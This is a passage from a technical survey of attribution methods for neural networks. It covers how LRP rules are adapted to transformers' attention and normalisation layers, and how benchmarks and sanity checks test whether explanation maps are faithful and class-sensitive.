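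*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a similar conflict between two axioms. Completeness contradicts a version of the sensitivity axiom that considers only a small neighbourhood of the input. For example, no small change to x affects the output of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, but completeness with a zero reference requires an attribution of 1.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as proof that the two properties cannot coexist. Their own impossibility result concerns retraining. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good networks may rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each network must change from one to the next. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below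 1 percent, but it leaves features tied when the data give no reason to prefer one. There is no contradiction for a single fixed network, and a high rank can be correct for that network but be little evidence about the next one trained on the same data.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a question about a particular feature by running the model many times while varying that feature. This takes little computation for a handful of features but a lot for every pixel of a photograph, so an attribution map can still help to choose which features to test.

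## How do the rules change for transformers?

LRP's rules suit networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and divide them by their standard deviation, and at both steps gradient times input no longer conserves the logit. Researchers have proposed two main fixes, and which one performs better depends on the benchmark.

### How attention and normalisation break conservation

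A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and square patches in images. It represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A skip connection around each block adds the block's input to its output.

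The attention block computes three vectors from each token, called the query, the key and the value. The match between the query of token $j$ and the key of token $i$ gives a score $s_{ij}$. Softmax turns the scores for token $j$'s query into weights $p_{ij}$, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i$$

Each value is a linear function of its token, so the usual rules can propagate relevance through it. The attention weights also depend on the tokens, which makes attention harder to handle.

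Suppose an attention block reads two tokens, each a single number that also serves as its value. Token 1 is 3 and token 2 is 1. Each token's score is 0.549 times the token times the query, which is 1 and comes from elsewhere in the network. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.

Under gradient times input, token 1 receives 2.25 through its value. It receives another 0.62 through its score, because raising token 1 would also draw more attention to it. Token 2 receives 0.25 through its value and −0.21 through its score, and the query receives 0.41. The total is 3.32 instead of 2.5, a surplus of 0.82. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves for centred inputs that the surplus depends on twice the covariance between scores and values, and the same formula gives the surplus here. Since scores and values come from the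 same tokens, the covariance will rarely be zero.

Layer normalisation does more damage. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by the standard deviation. The list (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1), and so does (6, 2). In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling the input doubles the output, which is why gradient times input adds up to the logit there. Here doubling the input changes nothing, so the products add up to zero. In practice the denominator includes a small constant ε, and the fraction of relevance that gets through is

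$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, gradient times input passes only about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance back through a normalisation layer. Skip connections carry some relevance around the normalisation layers inside the blocks, but many transformers also have one directly before the classifier, which no skip connection bypasses. When Ali and colleagues explained a transformer that classifies handwritten digits, the sums from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the scores they should have equalled.

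### Freezing the attention weights

Ali and colleagues propose a repair that treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. With the weights fixed at 0.75 and 0.25, the attention block is a linear layer, and the basic rule gives the two tokens 2.25 and 0.25. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first output of the normalisation example is (x₁ − x₂)/2. The inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output's value of 1. Later papers call this method conservative propagation, or CP-LRP.

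Giving the attention weights no relevance is the same choice that worked best for the gates of LSTMs. In a transformer, it means that queries and keys receive no relevance either. The relevance map therefore shows what each token contributed given where the model attended, but not why it attended there.

Ali and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, using an insertion test that starts from a text of placeholder tokens. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the area under the curve was 0.847 for gradient times input. Freezing only the attention weights raised it to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Freezing both was best on all nine of their data sets, but on two of them freezing attention alone was slightly worse than changing nothing. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation layers, although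 later work has argued mainly about attention.

A program can leave a normalisation layer unmodified without producing an error. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that timm, a widely used library of image models, defines variants of the layer that bypass a change made to the standard version. Each token's relevances below such a layer then add up to exactly zero. The map still has a highest-ranked pixel, so it can pass a test that checks only whether this pixel lies on the object. Their software stops if any normalisation layer runs unmodified. In other programs, comparing the sum of the relevances with the logit takes little computation and can catch the same fault.

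### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, accept that freezing the weights improved attributions considerably, but object that it avoids the nonlinear part of attention instead of explaining it. Their method gives relevance to the attention weights as well. At each product of a weight and a value, the two factors receive half of the relevance each. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the scores:

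$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_{i'} R_{p_{i'}}\Big)$$

Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so these again receive half each.

In the example, the weights receive relevances of 1.125 and 0.125, and so do the values. The softmax rule gives the scores, 1.65 and 0.55, relevances of 0.31 and −0.10. The second halving adds 0.15 to token 1, subtracts 0.05 from token 2 and gives the query 0.10. The last row of the table shows the effect of masking each token, which leaves all the attention on the other.

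| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.87 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 3.32 |
| CP-LRP | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.50 |
| AttnLRP | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| Leave-one-out score, by masking | 1.50 | −0.50 | – | – |

AttnLRP distributes only 1.46 of the 2.5 because its softmax rule does not conserve relevance. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) justify the loss by comparing it to the relevance a bias absorbs. The softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. The loss can be large in practice. Nishankar and colleagues report that 29 percent of the relevance survived with AttnLRP's softmax rule, compared with 82 percent with CP-LRP. They conclude that AttnLRP's result is no longer a decomposition of the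 logit and use CP-LRP by default.

Halving has a separate problem: the relevance each factor receives depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the factor 4 receives 12 and the others 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the factor 2 receives 12 and the others 6 each.

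| Calculation | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out score | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both versions compute the same function but get different attributions, so the rule violates implementation invariance. An equal three-way split would give 8 to each factor, but the rule splits relevance between only two factors at a time. Gradient times input gives 24 to each factor regardless of the order of multiplication, so the attributions sum to three times the score.

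You et al. also trained a small classifier of handwritten digits using attention without a softmax. Such a network can multiply queries by keys first, or keys by values first, and get the same result. AttnLRP's maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer applies the softmax between the two multiplications, so their order can't simply be changed. The experiment therefore shows a defect in the rule, but not how much it distorts the maps of standard transformers.

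### Both methods as modified gradients

As with the gamma rule, a program can compute CP-LRP or AttnLRP by rewriting parts of the network so that only the derivatives change, and then running gradient times input. For CP-LRP, the program marks the attention weights and standard deviations as constants, which takes one extra call at each place in the code. AttnLRP leaves the attention weights and the softmax as they are, but replaces every product $ab$ in the attention block by

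$$\tfrac12\,ab + \left[\tfrac12\,ab\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

Where two activations are multiplied, AttnLRP halves the derivative so that both factors receive equal relevance. AttnLRP and CP-LRP both replace the slope of smooth activation functions such as GELU, a relative of ReLU, with the ratio of output to input, so that relevance passes through unchanged. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations of CP-LRP left this step out. They also prove that gradient times input on the rewritten networks gives the same relevances as the explicit rules. Their version of AttnLRP ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original software.

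Written this way, the methods differ only in how much of the gradient they keep inside the attention block. Gradient times input keeps all of it. CP-LRP keeps the part that passes through the values and drops the part that passes through the scores. AttnLRP keeps half of the part through the values and a quarter of the part through the scores, which is halved twice. For token 1, AttnLRP gives 2.25/2 + 0.62/4 = 1.28.

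The halving also affects how tokens compare when their relevance passes through different numbers of attention blocks. Each attention block halves the relevance that passes through its values, while skip connections pass relevance on in full. Relevance that reaches a token through the values of three attention blocks is one eighth of what it would be under CP-LRP, compared with one half for a token only one block away. The two methods can therefore rank tokens differently even when the attention scores don't contribute.

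Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, apply the same separation to whole vision transformers, the transformers that classify images. They write each layer as a matrix $L(X)$ that depends on the input $X$ and also acts on it, plus a bias. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

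The effective transformation describes what the layer did to this input, and the operator variation describes how the matrix would change if the input changed. For token 2 in the example, the two parts are 0.25 and −0.21, so they nearly cancel in the ordinary gradient. DAVE drops the operator variation, just as CP-LRP drops the gradient through the attention weights.

The remaining map often shows the grid of patches into which the transformer cut the image. To remove this grid, DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes a map and rotates the map back. It repeats this 50 times and averages the results. On the model ViT-B/16, DAVE's highest-ranked point lay inside the labelled object in 60 percent of cases, against 58 percent for AttnLRP and 33 percent for gradient times input. On a newer model, DeiT III, the figures were 66, 54 and 30 percent.

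These gains reflect the combined effect of dropping the operator variation and averaging, so they don't show that freezing attention helps on its own. The averaged matrix also comes from 50 altered images, so multiplying it by the original image may not give relevances that add up to the original logit.

### Relevance for a token's position

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. BERT, a language model from 2018, adds a learned position vector to each word's vector. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods give position no relevance of its own. If a word contributes 3 to one of these sums and its position contributes 1, a relevance of 4 should split into 3 and 1. A map that counts only the word's share loses a quarter of the relevance. Ali and colleagues avoid this loss because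 they compute relevance for the sum of the two vectors.

Llama and many other recent language models instead rotate each query and key in every layer, by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues give the rotation half of the relevance that arrives at each rotated query and key. This needs a method like AttnLRP, because queries and keys receive no relevance under CP-LRP. Bakish and colleagues then sum the rotation's positive shares over all layers and add the total to the positive relevance of the word itself.

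On a Llama 2 model trained to classify film reviews, this raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.779 for AttnLRP to 0.796. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries much of the evidence, but a token's positional relevance is a fixed fraction of the relevance of its query and key, which also depend on the word. A word that matters to attention will therefore receive high positional relevance wherever it appears.

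Much of the gain also depends on how the method adds up the shares. Without the separate positive totals for each layer, the score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Because the method discards negative shares, evidence against the class is lost and the final numbers no longer add up to the logit, even though the argument for positional relevance started from conservation. In image experiments, the method was better than AttnLRP at identifying patches the model didn't need, but in three of six comparisons it was worse at identifying patches whose removal hurt the prediction.

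### Finding the subject of a verb

After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should predict "are" instead of "is", because the subject is "keys". Arras and colleagues used such cases to test whether attribution methods find the right word. They collected about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. Much of the evidence that supports both forms cancels in this difference, so the rest should concentrate on the subject.

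The mean reciprocal rank averages a score over the sentences that the model got right. The score is 1 if the highest-ranked token of the subject comes first, ½ if it comes second and ⅓ if it comes third. Random rankings score about a third for GPT-2 and Llama, because the texts average only 11 tokens.

The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, a method by Ferrando and colleagues that also freezes the attention weights and the standard deviation. It splits the logit among the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks, then traces the attention blocks' contributions back to the input tokens, using matrices that record how much each token contributed to each attention output. It does not trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back, so the tokens do not account for the whole logit.

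| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

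Arras and colleagues call the second method LRP. On both Llama models, AttnLRP is clearly the best. On both GPT-2 models the order reverses, with ALTI-Logit first, CP-LRP second and AttnLRP third. Arras and colleagues do not know why the order differs between models with mostly similar components. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the sample is large and the pattern holds at two sizes in each family.

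Gradient times input is close to random on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama. It did much better when Ali's team tested it with insertion on film reviews, where it was a respectable baseline. On BERT-base, the size of the gradient, which ignores the word vector, narrowly beats both LRP methods.

The signs of the relevances were less useful than the rankings. Another measure counted a token as correct if it was inside the subject and had positive relevance, or outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit all scored below 0.5, worse than random signs, because they gave positive relevance to many words outside the subject. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong. A word outside the subject, such as a plural "were" earlier in the sentence, may well support the predicted form.

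The choice of ground truth can change the scores considerably. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues counted the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to a different one. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT2-small in that benchmark, compared with 0.81 in the corrected test.

### Predicting the effect of masking a word

You et al. compared the methods' scores with leave-one-out scores. They used BERT models trained to classify sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative, and removed each word by masking it from attention. They also removed words in two ranked orders. The removal score in the table is the difference between the results for the two orders, as in ABPC. Higher is better for both measures.

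| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP is much closer to the leave-one-out scores on SST, but the two methods are practically equal on IMDB. You et al. suggest that words in longer reviews are more strongly correlated with one another. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers, does poorly on both datasets. It never uses the class score, so its map is the same for every target class.

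Even a correlation of 0.52 is modest, and the two-token example shows one reason. Masking token 2 raises the output from 2.5 to 3, because token 1 then receives all the attention. Token 2's leave-one-out score is therefore −0.5, although all three attribution methods give it positive relevance. For a single attention block whose scores do not otherwise change, masking token $i$ lowers the output by

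$$\frac{p_i\,(v_i - y)}{1 - p_i}$$

A token's effect depends on how far its value lies above the average that the block computed. CP-LRP instead credits the token with $p_i v_i$, which measures the value relative to zero.

To find where AttnLRP goes wrong, You and colleagues replaced its attention rule with CP-LRP's in only some layers. The middle and late layers made the most difference. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of 12. They blame the softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current scores to estimate a change that may be large. When the attention weights are nearly equal, that slope may be a poor predictor of what happens when a word is removed. But the replacement also removes the halving, so the improvement could have come from either change.

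### Why the benchmarks disagree

How the rules perform depends on the model, as the reversal between GPT-2 and Llama shows, but also on the test. On BERT, AttnLRP ranks the subject of a verb higher than CP-LRP does, while CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out scores on sentiment. The tasks also differ, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. The SST results are clearer evidence that the test matters, because different rules do better on the two measures even though the model and sentences are the same.

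Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing a single word, so they can be a poor guide to the removal score, which depends on removing many words in order. On IMDB, ranking words by their leave-one-out scores gets less than half the removal score of either LRP method, so a method that reproduced those scores perfectly would also score lower than both. Long reviews repeat their verdict in many words, and leave-one-out scores underrate such redundant evidence. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing one word has reason to prefer CP-LRP on BERT, but this is a weak reason to prefer it for finding all the words that convey the verdict.

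Image benchmarks disagree in a similar way. On ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* placed 71 percent of the relevance inside the object's outline with its setting tuned for localisation, which freezes the attention weights. The share fell to 62 percent with the full gradient through the attention block, though tuning with frozen weights may have enlarged the gap. Nishankar and colleagues found the opposite on ViT-B, where AttnLRP's softmax rule localised objects better than CP-LRP but had more than twice the conservation error. The two studies used different alternatives to freezing. AttnLRP keeps only a quarter of the gradient that passes through the attention scores, while the full gradient includes all of it.

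In the tests in *Playing the Network Backward*, AttnLRP placed 64 percent of the relevance inside the object, less than the paper's own method with frozen attention. But AttnLRP did better than that method when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels, scoring 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). A localisation score counts relevance on the background as an error even when the network used the background, as it may use water to recognise a boat.

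## How can one test whether an explanation depends on the class?

Most of the tests so far explained only one class per input, usually the predicted class, so they cannot show whether the map would change for another class. One can test this by explaining the same input for two classes and comparing the maps. This takes little work, but the result is easy to misread because the logits for two classes can depend on the same features.

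### When two maps should differ

The correct maps are known for the linear classifier with the classes cat, dog and car. Its three features contribute 6, 1 and 0 to the cat logit, 6, −1 and 1 to the dog logit, and −2, 0 and 0 to the car logit. Feature 1, which might stand for fur, contributes most to both the cat and dog logits. The classifier uses it in the same way for both animals, so a method that gave cat and dog different top features would be wrong.

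Similar maps are therefore not an error in themselves. A method lacks class sensitivity if its maps stay similar when the evidence differs. For example, in the small network with two hidden units, logit A is 4 and logit B is 3 at the input (1, 1).

| | Class A: x₁, x₂ | Class B: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 3, −1 | 1, 3 |
| Basic rule | 5, −1 | 0, 3 |
| Positive-only rule | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

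The leave-one-out scores show that class A depends mainly on x₁ and class B mainly on x₂. The basic rule ranks x₁ higher for A and x₂ higher for B, as it should. The positive-only rule gives x₁ three times the relevance of x₂ for A but gives them equal relevance for B, so its map changes between the classes, but less than the evidence does.

In this network, finding out how the evidence differs takes two extra runs. In a photograph with 50,000 heavily interacting pixels, nobody knows the correct map for either class. A sound test therefore needs inputs where the evidence for the two classes is known, or at least reasonably expected, to differ.

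### Measuring how much a map changes

The usual measures are the Euclidean distance between the maps, the rank correlation of their features, and the overlap of their top-ranked features. Researchers often take absolute values before ranking. The table shows these measures for the correct maps of the linear classifier.

| Measure | Cat and dog | Cat and car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.24 | 8.06 |
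| Rank correlation, signed | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| Rank correlation, absolute | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Same top feature, signed | yes | no |
| Same top feature, absolute | yes | yes |

Feature 1 is the strongest evidence for a cat and the only evidence against a car. The signed measures reflect this difference, but by the absolute measures, the cat and car maps are just as similar as the cat and dog maps. Someone who saw only the absolute values might conclude that the method ignores the class, even though all three maps are exactly right.

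Distance has a different weakness in that it depends on scale. Suppose a method divides every logit equally among the three features. It gives each feature 2.33 for cat and 2 for dog, so the distance between the maps is 0.58 even though neither map contains any information about the features.

In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) explained VGG-19's outputs for two randomly chosen classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the distance between the two maps. Plain gradients and LRP with the epsilon rule had much larger distances than Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Deep Taylor decomposition, which amounts to the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, also had a larger distance than Guided Backprop. On individual images, however, the two deep Taylor maps were either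 almost identical or differed because one class had a negative logit and an all-zero map. Deng and colleagues therefore concluded that deep Taylor decomposition was insensitive to the class, despite its larger average distance.

They also used the same two classes for all 1,000 photographs, most of which presumably showed neither class. A large distance in this experiment means that a map changed, but not that it changed correctly.

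### Changing the network instead of the class

People often confuse class sensitivity with dependence on the model's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested dependence on the weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their weight test, described earlier, they replaced the trained weights with random values and kept the target class fixed; a good map should change. In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

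Plain gradients passed both tests, while Guided Backprop maps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces images similar to some of the maps. A convincing outline of a bird is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the network's output.

For gradient times input, the result depended on the sign. The signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The absolute correlation stayed much higher, and the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their weights. Adebayo and colleagues explain this by the input itself, which is a factor in every attribution and can dominate the gradient. The same factor is present when one compares two classes, because

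$$\left|x_i\,\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \left|x_i\,\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

both contain $|x_i|$. A pixel close to zero ranks low for every class, so the two absolute maps will tend to correlate even if the gradients are unrelated.

At the output layer, randomizing weights and changing the class being explained test much the same thing. Replacing the last layer's weights for one class with random numbers creates, in effect, a new class computed from the same hidden units, so a map that doesn't change after this replacement probably doesn't depend on the class either. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. In lower layers the two tests can give different results, since a map can depend strongly on the early layers' weights and still be the same for every class.

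### What is wrong with ranking methods by randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests and removal tests give opposite results. Guided Backprop and several LRP rules did poorly under randomisation. But the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image were blurred one by one. The results were averages over 1,000 ImageNet images. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and easy to check.

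One argument is about noise. Randomisation tests often compare maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which multiplies two factors for each patch of the image. One factor compares the patch's mean value in maps $A$ and $B$, and the other compares its pattern:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C}$$

Here $C$ is a constant. Both factors are 1 for identical maps. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to $C/(\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C)$, which is close to zero when the variances are large compared with $C$. Since low similarity counts as success, noise then gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradients score so well.

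The other argument is that part of an explanation should stay the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so the patch should stay irrelevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into another unit through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. By a theorem in the paper, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3 percent. Skip connections preserve even more. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

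Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution map should depend on the model's weights. They conclude that randomising the weights can show whether they affect the map at all, but not which of two methods is better if both pass the test.

Comparisons between classes have the same weakness. A method that drew a new random map for each class would look highly class-sensitive, because the rank correlation between two of its maps would be near zero and their top 5 percent of pixels would overlap by only about 5 percent. Also, if the lower layers do not respond to the lake, the maps for all classes should give it little relevance. A test that counts any difference between maps as class sensitivity therefore needs a second check that the relevance moved to the right place.

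### Grad-CAM

Many studies of class sensitivity concern Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed with this property in mind. It explains a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Such a layer produces many grids of activations, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM gives each channel $k$ one weight for the target class $c$, the average gradient of the logit over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

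$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM is similar to gradient times input with hidden activations as the features, except that it averages the gradient over positions first. It then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. The grid is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16), so Grad-CAM can show where an object is but not which of its details mattered.

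Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. Channel 1 responds to the cat with activations (4, 0), and channel 2 responds to the dog with (0, 3). If the cat logit weights the channels by 1 and −0.5, the weighted sum is (4, −1.5), and setting negative values to zero gives the cat map (4, 0). If the dog logit weights them by −0.5 and 1, the same steps give the dog map (0, 3), so the highlighted region moves from the cat to the dog.

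Selvaraju and colleagues used a photograph of this kind to illustrate their claim that Grad-CAM is class-sensitive. The Grad-CAM map covered only the cat for the class "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". The Guided Backprop maps for the two classes were nearly identical. The researchers also multiplied the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps to produce a detailed map called Guided Grad-CAM, which also switched between the animals when the class changed.

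Weight randomisation cannot replace a class test, because a method can distinguish a cat from a dog and still produce the same maps after the trained weights are randomised. Guided Grad-CAM is an example. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps did not change when they randomised the weights, although Grad-CAM's maps did.

### Generating the evidence for each class

A photograph of a cat and a dog is a better test than one of a single animal, but it still relies on the assumption that the evidence for each class lies in the matching animal. The network may use a sofa as evidence for both classes. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoid this assumption in *Do Explanations Explain?* by using the network to create the evidence. They start with an image of random noise and optimise a small patch in it until the patch activates a chosen class, keeping the network's weights fixed.

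In the two-feature scenario, the image contains patch $f_a$ for class $a$ and patch $f_b$ for class $b$. While optimising $f_a$, they minimise a loss that rewards activation of class $a$ and penalises any effect on the other class:

$$\mathcal{L}^a_{f_a} + \big(z_b(X_{\{f_a,f_b\}}) - z_b(X_{\{f_b\}})\big)^2$$

Here $X$ is the noise image, and its subscript lists the patches added to it. The squared term is zero if removing $f_a$ leaves the score of class $b$ unchanged. The patch $f_b$ is optimized with a corresponding loss. The focus of a good explanation should then move from one patch to the other when the target class changes.

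The score for this scenario takes the smaller of the two attributions at every pixel, adds these up over both patches, and divides by what each class's map gives to its own patch. With $R_i^a$ and $R_i^b$ for the attributions of pixel $i$ in the two maps, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in f_a\cup f_b}\min(R_i^a,\,R_i^b)}{\sum_{i\in f_a}R_i^a + \sum_{i\in f_b}R_i^b}$$

If each patch were a single pixel and each map assigned 8 to its own patch and 2 to the other, the score would be (2 + 2)/(8 + 8) = 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for maps that switch completely to 1 for identical maps, but only if no attribution is negative.

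The single-feature scenario has only the patch for class $a$, which the optimisation makes irrelevant to class $b$, so only the map for $a$ should highlight the patch. For each map, Khakzar and colleagues measure how concentrated the attributions are inside the patch compared with outside, and correlate these values for the two classes over many images. A lower correlation is again better.

They tested nine methods, including several not covered in earlier sections. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different channel weights, and FullGrad combines gradients and biases from all layers. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values with DeepLIFT's backward pass. IBA replaces hidden features with noise and keeps the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and Extremal Perturbation searches for such a region in the image itself.

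| Method | Two features | Single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| FullGrad | 0.931 | 0.951 |

Grad-CAM is the only method that does very well in both scenarios. Extremal Perturbation has the best score with two patches but a poor one with a single patch, a failure that a test with two objects would have missed. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods that remove features may select the only predictive region in the image, even if it predicts a different class.

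The single-feature score is a correlation, so it ignores scale. If the map for class $b$ always gave the patch a tenth of the concentration that the map for $a$ gave it, the score would still be 1. A high score shows that the two concentrations rise and fall together, but not that both maps highlight the patch equally. Sparse maps can get a good two-feature score by changing at random. Two independent maps that each highlight a random 5 percent of the pixels would score about 0.05, better than every method in the table except Extremal Perturbation. The images are also far from anything in the training data, and the optimisation satisfies its conditions only approximately. The benchmark still has an advantage over comparing two maps of an ordinary photograph, because the optimisation controls which patch matters to which class.

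The scores also depend on the layer. On a ResNet, applying Grad-CAM++ to the first of four stages instead of the last raised its two-feature score from 0.469 to 0.977, which means its maps for the two classes were nearly the same. The same change raised IBA's score from 0.191 to 0.327. Khakzar and colleagues describe a general loss of class sensitivity in earlier layers, but the single-feature scores do not support this. By that measure, both methods did best at the third stage, and IBA did worst at the last.

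The benchmark includes neither LRP nor gradient times input. The most similar methods it includes are integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, but their results do not apply directly to any particular LRP rule.

### The two most probable classes

In *CASE* (2025, since revised), Williamson, Ji and Dwyer propose a simpler test for ordinary photographs. They compute an attribution map for each of the network's two most probable classes, take the top 5 percent of pixels from each map, and measure the share of pixels that the two sets have in common. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those it classified correctly.

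A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the median overlap is below 50 percent. It ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50 percent and compares the ranks of those below with the ranks of those above. The null hypothesis is that the median is 50 percent or more, so a method passes if its p-value is small. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet for five existing methods, all of which weight or combine the activations of a convolutional layer.

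| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.00 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. Across all methods and networks, 10 of the 20 tests passed. Williamson and colleagues also tested their own method, CASE, which removes evidence that the target class shares with competing classes. It passed on all four networks.

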